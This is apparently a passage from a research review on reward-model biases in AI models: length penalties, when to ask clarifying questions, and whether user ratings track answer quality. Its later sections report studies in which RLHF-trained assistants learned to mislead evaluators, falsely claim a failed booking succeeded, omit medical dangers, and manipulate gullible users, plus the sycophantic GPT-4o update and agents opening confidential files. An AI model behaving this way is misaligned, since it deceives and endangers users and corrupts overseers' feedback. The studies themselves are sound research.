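With a length penalty, the policy became more confident and less accurate on trivia, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the penalty a success. Without a penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

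Lamparth and colleagues suggest a mechanism: caveats use up tokens, and reward models already score them lower. Fein and colleagues found that putting "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. At the highest length penalty, dropping a ten-token caveat raises the score by a further 0.8 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula is equivalent to being preferred by 69% of raters. This mechanism explains the assistant's overconfidence better than its lost accuracy, which might have a separate cause. The experiment also used only one small assistant and one reward model.

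A length penalty could also favour sycophantic answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the request. However, sycophancy didn't change significantly in their training experiment.

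No test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell whether a correction to a reward model has succeeded, moved the bias or gone too far, even when every answer's true value is known. The proof keeps the test data, reward and correction the same, and shows that changing only the base model can change the outcome. The remedy is to optimise a policy against the corrected reward, then measure its accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. In a survey of 30 published methods, none had enough of these measurements reported to establish success.

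In their own re-test of locally weighted regression, the average correlation between reward and length across all requests together fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute size. But best-of-n compares answers to the same request, and within requests all four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after this correction. On mathematics problems, all five reward models tended to score longer answers higher, and best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

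### Visible answers and hidden reasoning

Many current assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user often sees little or none of it. Hidden reasoning uses computing power and makes the user wait longer, but it doesn't add to what they have to read. A penalty on all tokens discourages this reasoning as well as padding in the answer, so it could make the answer worse without saving the user any reading.

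Process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer, also favour length. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps without changing their logic, and the scores went up. Their correction combines a penalty per token with a second network that estimates how much of the score is due to wordiness. This network receives the step with random noise added, which makes it rely on style more than meaning.

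The researchers used the corrected model to choose among 16 solutions that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote for each competition mathematics problem. Accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the length of the chosen solutions fell from 556 to 313 tokens. A fixed penalty per token, used alone, reduced the length to 495 tokens without improving accuracy. So some reasoning is padding too, and a fixed penalty is a poor way to identify it.

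Assistants that reason at length don't necessarily give long answers. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured only the visible answers to 304 requests that needed just a few words or one line of code. They counted how many characters each answer had beyond the shortest sufficient one, took the median for each of three kinds of request, and averaged the three medians. On this measure, GPT-5.2 exceeded the minimum by 87 characters without reasoning and 90 with it.

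The excess varied more than tenfold across the 76 assistants tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the least, at 23 characters. Newer models tended to write more excess text, but the correlation between release date and excess length was weak (0.21). GPT-5.2 added a median of 190 characters to its replies to vague messages such as "help", where a brief question would have been enough, and about 50 to factual answers. These additions are only a sentence or two, and some readers may welcome an extra fact about Jupiter after asking which planet is largest.

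On harder tasks, AI answers can be pages longer than expert ones. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared AI research agents' answers with expert answers, which averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged about 2,320. Much of the extra text was headings, background and undisputed steps. More accurate models generally wrote more, but GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words, so answers didn't need to be as long as the other models' to be accurate.

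None of these measurements shows that reward models caused the length. Developers also train assistants on example answers and give them instructions about style, both of which can affect length. Some providers that charge by the token may also have a reason to tolerate wordiness.

### When a longer answer serves the reader

Readers often rate longer answers higher. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people who compared answers to their own requests. Length was at least as strongly associated with ratings as text-based measures of the qualities people said they cared about, such as factuality. But the data were collected in 2023 and the median answer was 57 words long, and a preference for 100 words over 50 is weak evidence that people would prefer 1,000 words over 500.

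*MemUse* (2026) found a similar preference in 1,270 conversations with 29 users, whose satisfaction rose with the length of the replies. But when users referred to something they had discussed before, long replies that missed the reference lowered satisfaction.

People may also value text they don't fully read. In a small study of health questions, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants tended to scan long answers for the relevant parts, yet said they valued the length. That could be sensible, since a reader who can skim spends less time on each extra paragraph. But length can also raise trust without good reason. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read an AI's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even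 when the answers were no more accurate. A rater influenced in this way would score the longer answer higher and train the reward model to do the same.

Whether length helps also depends on the medium. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), people had to decide whether an AI's answer was right. Longer explanations helped those who read them on a screen but hurt those who listened to them, perhaps because a listener can't skip ahead or go back.

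Longer answers do less well in studies that measure understanding or results instead of ratings. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that after longer replies from an AI tutor, students showed less understanding and were more often confused again. At any given length, replies with more concrete detail were associated with better understanding. Students with harder problems may have received longer replies, so the study can't show that shortening the replies would help.

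*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated users who revealed their needs bit by bit. On five of six tasks, assistants performed 10–50% better in the conversations with the shortest replies than in those with the longest. In real conversations about finance, however, *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found no consistent link between length and difficulty. Among replies written in hard-to-read language, longer ones were associated with less misunderstanding, possibly because the extra words explained that language.

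An extra paragraph is worth including if it tells the reader something useful enough to justify the time it takes to read. Raters can apply this standard if the developer asks them to. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of comparisons, tell raters to judge wordiness against what the request calls for, so two answers of equal length can get different ratings.

A request doesn't always show how long an answer the user wants. Chen and colleagues found that people differ consistently in how much they reward length, but that a typical history of six conversations was too short to estimate an individual's taste well. People's explicit requests were more informative. Those who had asked for something shorter, even in a previous conversation, rewarded length less when they rated answers, and those who had asked for something longer rewarded it more. If the student choosing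 a laptop on her phone once writes "just tell me which one", the assistant learns more about the length she wants than it could from a handful of her ratings.

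## Do assistants ask too many clarifying questions, or too few?

Assistants make both mistakes, sometimes in the same task. They ask about details that don't affect the result, and guess when they should ask about something important. A clarifying question is useful if the user's answer would improve the result enough to justify the effort of answering.

### When is a question worth its cost?

Researchers often describe this choice as an assistance game, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2016. The user and the assistant share one goal, but only the user knows what it is. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapt the framework to conversation. The user has an intent θ that the assistant can't observe, and she opens with a request that reveals only part of it. The two then take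 turns. The assistant can ask a question or act, and the user can reply, correct a mistake or end the conversation. Both receive the same payoff,

$$G(\text{final state},\theta)-\text{total cost}.$$

$G$ measures how well the result fits the intent. The cost covers reading the assistant's questions, writing replies and receiving a wrong answer. So the payoff is close to user welfare as defined earlier. The assistant has to maximise this payoff without knowing θ.

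Suppose that when the student asks for a laptop, there is a 60% chance that she wants a light one for writing essays and a 40% chance that she needs a powerful one for 3D modelling. The right recommendation is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. A clarifying question subtracts $c$ from the value she gets, and correcting a wrong answer subtracts $k$, which is less than 1.

| What the assistant does | Average value to the student |
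|---|---|
| Recommends the light machine, and she can't correct it | 0.6 |
| Recommends the light machine, and she can correct it | 0.6 + 0.4(1 − k) = 1 − 0.4k |
| Asks first, then recommends the right machine | 1 − c |

If the first answer is final, the assistant should ask when the burden of replying is less than 0.4, which is the question's value of information (the expected improvement in the result from knowing the reply). If the student can correct a wrong answer, the assistant should ask only when that burden is less than $0.4k$, where $k$ is the burden of making a correction. With $k=0.25$, for instance, the limit is 0.1. When replying is as burdensome as correcting, asking is never worthwhile, because every student has to reply but only 40% would have had to correct anything.

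This case for answering first depends on the student noticing the mistake. If she notices a wrong recommendation with probability $q$, the limit becomes $0.4(1-q+qk)$. With $k=0.25$, it rises from 0.1 if she always notices to 0.25 if she notices half the time. The limit also rises with the stakes. If the assistant orders the laptop itself and a wrong, unreturnable machine is worth −1, a question is worth asking as long as the trouble it causes is below 0.8. Unhelpful replies lower the limit. If one student in five says "whatever you think", a question before a final answer is worth 0.32 instead of 0.4.

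A question's value of information is different from the amount of uncertainty it removes. Suppose the student is equally likely to want a black or a silver laptop, and every suitable laptop comes in both colours. Asking about colour removes one bit of uncertainty, slightly more than the 0.97 bits removed by asking what she will use the laptop for. But knowing her preferred colour wouldn't change which laptop the assistant recommends, so asking about it has no value.

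An assistant also has options between asking and guessing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts their responses to vague requests into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed the gap. If the assistant writes "I've assumed you won't be doing 3D work", the student is more likely to notice a wrong guess. It could also recommend one machine for each purpose, which is better than asking if the extra reading takes her less effort than a reply.

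### Unnecessary questions and missing ones

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of models on long tasks. They took complete task descriptions and removed details such as a filename, a deadline or the required output, producing 285 incomplete versions. AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks over many steps) then attempted these versions with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing details. In the results below, a task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

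| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools: attempts with a question | 97% | 73% | 50% |
| Success without and with questions | 42%, 74% | 39%, 71% | 44%, 65% |
| Office work: attempts with a question | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| Success without and with questions | 34%, 40% | 29%, 35% | 32%, 36% |
| Repairing code: attempts with a question | 81% | 11% | 0% |
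| Success without and with questions | 69%, 91% | 79%, 79% | 73%, 72% |

On the software-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking questions, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many. On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked readily and benefited, while the other two models rarely or never asked and gained nothing. Asking readily can therefore be wasteful in one kind of work and useful in another.

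Pu and colleagues also had an LLM judge look for faults in the attempts that included questions. It flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of these attempts and too little in 21%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 8% and 31%. A model can make both errors by asking about a detail it could have inferred and failing to ask about one it couldn't.

Agents ask more questions when told that the user has time to answer. When told the user was a busy executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions across 300 attempts at the software-tool tasks, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. When told the user was a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. On average, each additional question added about half as much as each of the first 124. Whether the additional questions were worth asking depends on how much an interruption burdens the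 user, which the study didn't measure.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, put a price on questions in RegretBench, a benchmark they released in July 2026. Each ambiguous request has a list of possible meanings, one of which the simulated user has in mind. The assistant can ask up to five questions before it answers, and the whole conversation gets a reward of

$$R=U-C-P.$$

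$U$ is 1 if the assistant identifies the right meaning and 0 otherwise. $C$ is a charge for every token the assistant uses, and $P$ adds penalties for faults such as asking an irrelevant question or continuing to ask once the meaning is clear. Regret is the gap between this reward and the reward of a planner that knows the possible meanings and the useful questions. To allow for differences between requests, Ta and colleagues divide it by the most that clarification could have gained:

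$$\text{normalised regret}=\frac{R_{\text{planner}}-R_{\text{assistant}}}{R_{\text{planner}}-R_{\text{best immediate answer}}}.$$

A value of 0 matches the planner, 1 is no better than answering immediately, and anything above 1 is worse.

| Model | Right meaning | Questions asked | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.97 |
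| K2-V2 | 39% | almost none | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | 8.75 |

K2-V2 rarely asked questions and usually got the meaning wrong. Llama 4 Scout was right as often as GPT-4.1 but asked nearly twice as many questions, so by this measure it did little better than if it had answered straight away. K2-Think V2 asked the most and did far worse, although much of its regret comes from long messages. It used about eleven times as much text per question as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

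The results also depend on the user and the task. When the simulated user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked an average of 2.0 questions instead of 1.1, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Requests for product recommendations, like the student's, were harder still. Of the three models tested on them, the best had a normalised regret of 0.99 after 2.4 questions, so its questions barely justified the effort of answering them. Grok 4.1 Fast asked 2.9 questions and had a regret of 2.01. These rankings depend on how heavily the researchers weighted the burden of answering questions, and a user making an expensive purchase might gladly answer more.

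### Why the number of questions is a poor guide

Failing to ask is the more common error when agents work largely on their own. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, making the goal, the background information or the rules either ambiguous or absent. The agents asked for clarification in 32% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 5% when a rule was missing. In the runs with a missing rule, they completed 78% of the tasks and broke the rule in every completed one, for example by opening files with confidential data. An agent may have no sign that a missing rule exists, but even when the instructions mentioned a rule and left its scope unclear, the agents asked in just 6% of runs.

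The software around a model also affects how often it asks questions. Huang and colleagues ran every model in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with instructions and tools. In one harness, models asked questions in 27% of runs with incomplete information, compared with 9–11% in the others. That difference was larger than the one between models. A question rate measured in one product may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's rate in another.

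Asking more often doesn't help if the questions are about the wrong things. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which a person knows facts that the agent's records omit. For instance, a van might have to return by 10:00, which rules out the route that otherwise looks best. They paired many of these facts with similar ones that leave the best plan unchanged, such as a deadline that a second van would meet anyway. An optimisation program can solve each task with and without a fact, so they could calculate the exact value of knowing it.

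GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 8.2 questions per task, yet 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. Missing information caused most of its poor planning. On a scale from 0 for the best plan to 1 for an impossible one, its first plans averaged 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it received all the facts at the start. The three agents that asked regularly uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the irrelevant facts that resembled them. GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions per task, and 98% of its first plans were impossible. GLM-5.3 Flash therefore asked too few questions, while GPT-6.1 Sol asked many about irrelevant facts and missed some relevant ones.

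Both errors also occur in longer conversations. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that most models asked too little as a conversation went on, but too much when the simulated user refused to answer. Training can improve the decision about whether to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and chose correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases, while other methods with similar question rates were often less accurate. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), fine-tuning on financial questions quickly improved the choice between asking and answering, but models still struggled to answer correctly once the user had clarified.

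None of these benchmarks measures how much of the problem comes from optimising a reward model. Such training could plausibly discourage questions, since raters usually judge a question without seeing the answer it leads to. Clarifying turns also fare worse in thumbs-up data. Training on simulated later turns is one attempt to reward useful questions.

### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Instead of training an assistant to ask at the right rate, a developer can have it estimate the value of each question before asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tried this in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, and did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues developed a fuller method in September 2026, called REVOIR, which also considers whether the user could correct a wrong answer. For question answering, each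 turn works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean. It scores how well each fits the conversation so far, and REVOIR scales the scores so that they sum to one. These are the assistant's beliefs about the user's intent.
2. The model writes five candidate questions. For each question, it simulates the reply that a user with each possible intent would give.
3. After each simulated reply, REVOIR updates its beliefs and drafts a new answer. The model then scores that answer against the possible intents.
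4. REVOIR averages these scores using its current beliefs and subtracts the cost of the question and the reply. The best result is the value of asking.
5. It also drafts an answer without asking and scores it in the same way. If the user can make corrections, it adds the expected benefit of answering again after one.
6. It asks if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting, and otherwise gives its answer.

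In symbols, with $b$ for the current beliefs and $b'$ for the beliefs after a reply, the value of a question is

$$V^{\text{ask}}(b)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{reply}}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b')\big]-C(\text{question})-C(\text{reply}),$$

and REVOIR asks if and only if $V^{\text{ask}}(b)>V^{\text{act}}(b)$. For the student, acting is worth 0.6 when the answer is final and $1-0.4k$ when she can correct it, and asking is worth $1-c$, so the rule gives the limits of 0.4 and $0.4k$. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus its belief in the likeliest intent, which is also 0.4 here.

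The method looks only one question ahead, so it can reject a question that would be useful only in combination with another. It also treats the user's behaviour as fixed, so it can't be used to test the claim that clarifying helps both sides escape a bad equilibrium. In the question-answering tests, messages were penalised only beyond a word limit, so a short question carried no penalty even though it would interrupt a real user.

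### What REVOIR gains

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. One language model simulated the user, and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with REVOIR at its tightest word limit.

| Method | Final answer: questions | Final answer: score | Correctable answer: questions and corrections | Correctable answer: score |
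|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Let the model decide whether to ask | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |

REVOIR scored about as well as letting the model decide, while asking roughly half as many questions. When the user could make corrections, it asked fewer still, 1.0 instead of 1.9. At its loosest word limit, the total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 to 3.9. Asking until fairly certain did worst of the interactive methods, because it kept asking after being more certain no longer improved the answer.

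The gain over answering directly is modest, though. REVOIR asked 1.9 questions on average before giving a final answer, and each added about 0.02 to the score. A user who would give up more than 0.02 of answer quality to avoid a question would have preferred the direct answer.

The advantage was much larger in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a policy fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than a policy that always asked, so more information doesn't guarantee a better result if the assistant uses it badly. In these runs, REVOIR had other simulated users' preferences as examples. Without them, it satisfied 50–52%, about the same as always asking, while asking an eleventh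 as many questions.

When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it requested fewer clarifications at higher reasoning settings, and very few above "low". Its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question.

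Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also scored well by giving several answers instead of asking a question. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. With some reasoning, its direct answers beat all the interactive methods tested, including REVOIR. The grader did not penalise length. A list is probably better than a question when it contains only four actors' names, but four complete laptop recommendations might take longer to read than a question takes to answer.

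### How real users differ from simulated ones

All of REVOIR's results come from simulated users, who reliably reject an answer that doesn't match their intent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked this by asking nine people to read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Of those 10, 6 conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. This suggests that some real users would have left with the wrong answer, so assistants can rely less on users to correct them and have more reason to ask first.

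People who do notice a mistake may not explain it. "No, not that one" is enough if the student's request has only two possible meanings, but with five it leaves four, and she may have to reject several recommendations. Tang and colleagues had 19 people take the user's role in 79 planning sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The agent still usually recovered, and only 8% of the final plans in these sessions were impossible to carry out, close to the 6% with simulated users.

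### Do questions make people less careful?

Besides getting information, a clarifying question may change how carefully the user reads the answer, which the calculation so far leaves out. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this in November 2026 with 180 people, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences and received recommendations based on their replies. The other half received recommendations straight away, and where a request left a preference open, the option was chosen at random.

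The researchers prepared all the recommendations in advance. For each person, one recommendation met every stated requirement and two each broke one requirement. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but a faulty answer recommended a lock that took two weeks to deliver. Participants could find every error by comparing the answer with a list of requirements that stayed on the screen.

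| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that it understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading each answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers whose error they pointed out | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered clarifying questions were more satisfied and spent about a third less time reading. They also accepted more answers of both kinds. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, so they may have felt that this task was settled without thinking better of the assistant overall.

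Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because the recommendations fitted these participants' preferences better and gave them fewer reasons to request changes. The drop in errors pointed out, from 38% to 30%, could also be chance. Comparing errors within the group that answered questions gives stronger evidence that people checked less carefully. They accepted 60% of the faulty answers and pointed out 23% of the errors when the error concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% and 37% when it concerned the part that the assistant hadn't asked about. A student who has just told the assistant she prefers a light laptop might see a light one recommended and overlook that it costs more than her stated budget.

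Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this came from being asked or from seeing an answer that reflected the reply, since the two always occurred together. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may check more carefully when they are spending their own money.

The experiment doesn't show that clarifying questions are harmful on balance, because both groups received the same number of faulty answers. In ordinary use, a good question should make some errors less likely. But if people accept 52% of faulty answers after questions and 39% without them, the questions have to prevent a quarter of faulty answers to keep the number accepted the same.

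Satisfaction ratings wouldn't show a developer whether clarifying questions had helped users. Participants gave their ratings before they learned about the planted errors, much as a real user rates an answer before discovering its mistakes. The group that let more errors through gave higher ratings. An assistant rewarded for such ratings could learn to ask questions that make people feel understood, whether or not their replies improve the answer. To measure welfare, the developer would have to check whether the plans people accept meet their requirements, and count the time users spend replying as well as the time they save on reading.

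## Do users' ratings show whether an answer was good for them?

A thumbs-up is evidence that an answer was good only if people approve good answers more often than bad ones. Suppose half of an assistant's laptop recommendations are sound, and students approve 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. A thumbs-up then raises the probability that a recommendation is sound from 50% to 67%. In terms of odds,

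$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{approved})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{bad})}.$$

The last fraction, which is 2 here, measures how informative a thumbs-up is. Training on ratings can shrink it. If the assistant learns to make unsound recommendations more persuasive, so that students approve 65% of them, overall approval rises from 60% to 73% even though no recommendation has improved. A thumbs-up then implies only a 55% chance that the recommendation is sound.

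### Approval and correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately on two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the passage answers, with three minutes per question and access to the text. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests.

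The training rewards imitated human judgement. For the passages, one run used a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on this kind of argument, and another used one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. People in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, writing 2.4 simple tests on average.

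| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the runs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. They tried at least as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

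The evaluators' comments suggest that, before training, arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or relied on irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easier to find.

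A control run rewarded true correctness instead. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators approved far fewer wrong outputs than after the main runs. On the passages, this reward did not encourage better arguments, so evaluators often marked themselves unsure even when the answer was right. A developer who compared models by approval would have preferred those from the main runs, which had learned to persuade evaluators rather than to do the task.

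These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

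The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. But the evaluators judged real outputs, and their errors suggest that careful people can fail to notice when a policy has started to exploit them. How often that happens in practice is unknown, and one corrected experiment can't settle it.

### Training on feedback from susceptible users

An assistant usually knows nothing about the hired rater who will judge its answer. It may know a lot about a user, from earlier messages or a stored profile, and can adapt its answer to whatever that person tends to approve. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains on such users' ratings. (Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues.)

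They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and trained it in repeated rounds. In each round, the assistant talked to simulated users, and a language model rated the conversations as those users would. They then trained the assistant to give more replies like those in the best-rated conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated ones.

In one scenario, the user asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. Within a few cycles, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should go at all. In another scenario, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as skipping a dose of medication after an organ transplant. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a pleasant experience, which could improve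 their ratings of later replies. The assistant learned to leave out the dangers, which made users more likely to go ahead.

At first, all the simulated users were what Williams and colleagues call gameable, meaning that their feedback rewarded harmful behaviour. The researchers then made only 2% of users gameable in a therapy-style scenario and gave the assistant notes about each user's character. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users while treating the others appropriately. In one demonstration, the assistant received the same message twice, with different notes, from a chef ashamed of shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the assistant offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him his wife should be more submissive.

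Being rare does little to protect gameable users. The formula for a KL-penalised policy applies separately to each context, so if the assistant can identify these users, the best-scoring way to treat them doesn't depend on how many there are. Average approval also hides the harm. If manipulation raised approval among gameable users from 50% to 90%, and they made up 2% of all users, overall approval would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity did not detect the harm either. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on these benchmarks as before training.

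The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores but made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the assistant from learning to lie, but the assistant learned to discourage bookings instead. For example, when the system failed for someone who wanted a film festival pass, the assistant agreed that reading so many subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first.

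In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (April 2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens tested when this kind of targeting occurs. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on modified versions of three of the scenarios, in which half the users were gameable. For each model, they measured how much more harmfully it treated gameable users than others. The table shows the rank correlations between this gap and model size.

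| Scenario | Correlation between size and harmful targeting |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | −0.84 |
| Advice about a first harmful act | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models targeted gameable users less in the therapy scenario but more in the other two. This is partly because the instructions in the therapy scenario gave the assistant the role of a therapist and stated that certain users were vulnerable, whereas in the advice scenario the only sign that someone wanted validation was the wording of their message. When Eshuijs and colleagues added the therapist role to the advice scenario, larger models no longer targeted gameable users more than smaller models did. When they also stated the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in wording, the pattern approached that of the therapy scenario. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings,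 but they are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle cues.

Size alone doesn't explain the protection in the therapy scenario. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Harmful answers could earn good ratings, but the safety-trained models also had harmless ways to earn them. For instance, asking the user a question raised the simulated rating in both the therapy and advice scenarios.

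The training method also affects whether a model learns harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues trained on the 10 highest-scoring and 10 lowest-scoring of 160 conversations, so even a rare harmful reply could become a training example if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training could reinforce a harmful reply only if the model produced it in that small sample. They suggest that this helps to preserve the effect of safety training. But a model's behaviour before training was a poor guide to what it would learn. One 4-billion-parameter model initially treated gameable users the same as others, but after training it targeted them more than two smaller models from the same family did.

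Language models supplied all the ratings in both studies. Eshuijs and colleagues also had a second model rate replies as the simulated users would, and its ratings agreed poorly with the first model's. The experiments show what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real users would give it.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI believes that user ratings were part of the reason an update to ChatGPT made it too flattering. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the GPT-4o update, which the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

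The update generally did well on existing sets of test questions, including ones about behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users given the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Expert testers who tried it by hand didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

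The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changes to memory, and more recent training data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main reward puts a candid answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of two changes adds 0.6 to the flattering answer. The candid answer still leads by 0.4 with either change alone, but trails by 0.2 with both, so optimisation starts to favour flattery.

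OpenAI thinks the thumbs-up data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It reports no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so it is uncertain how much the data contributed.

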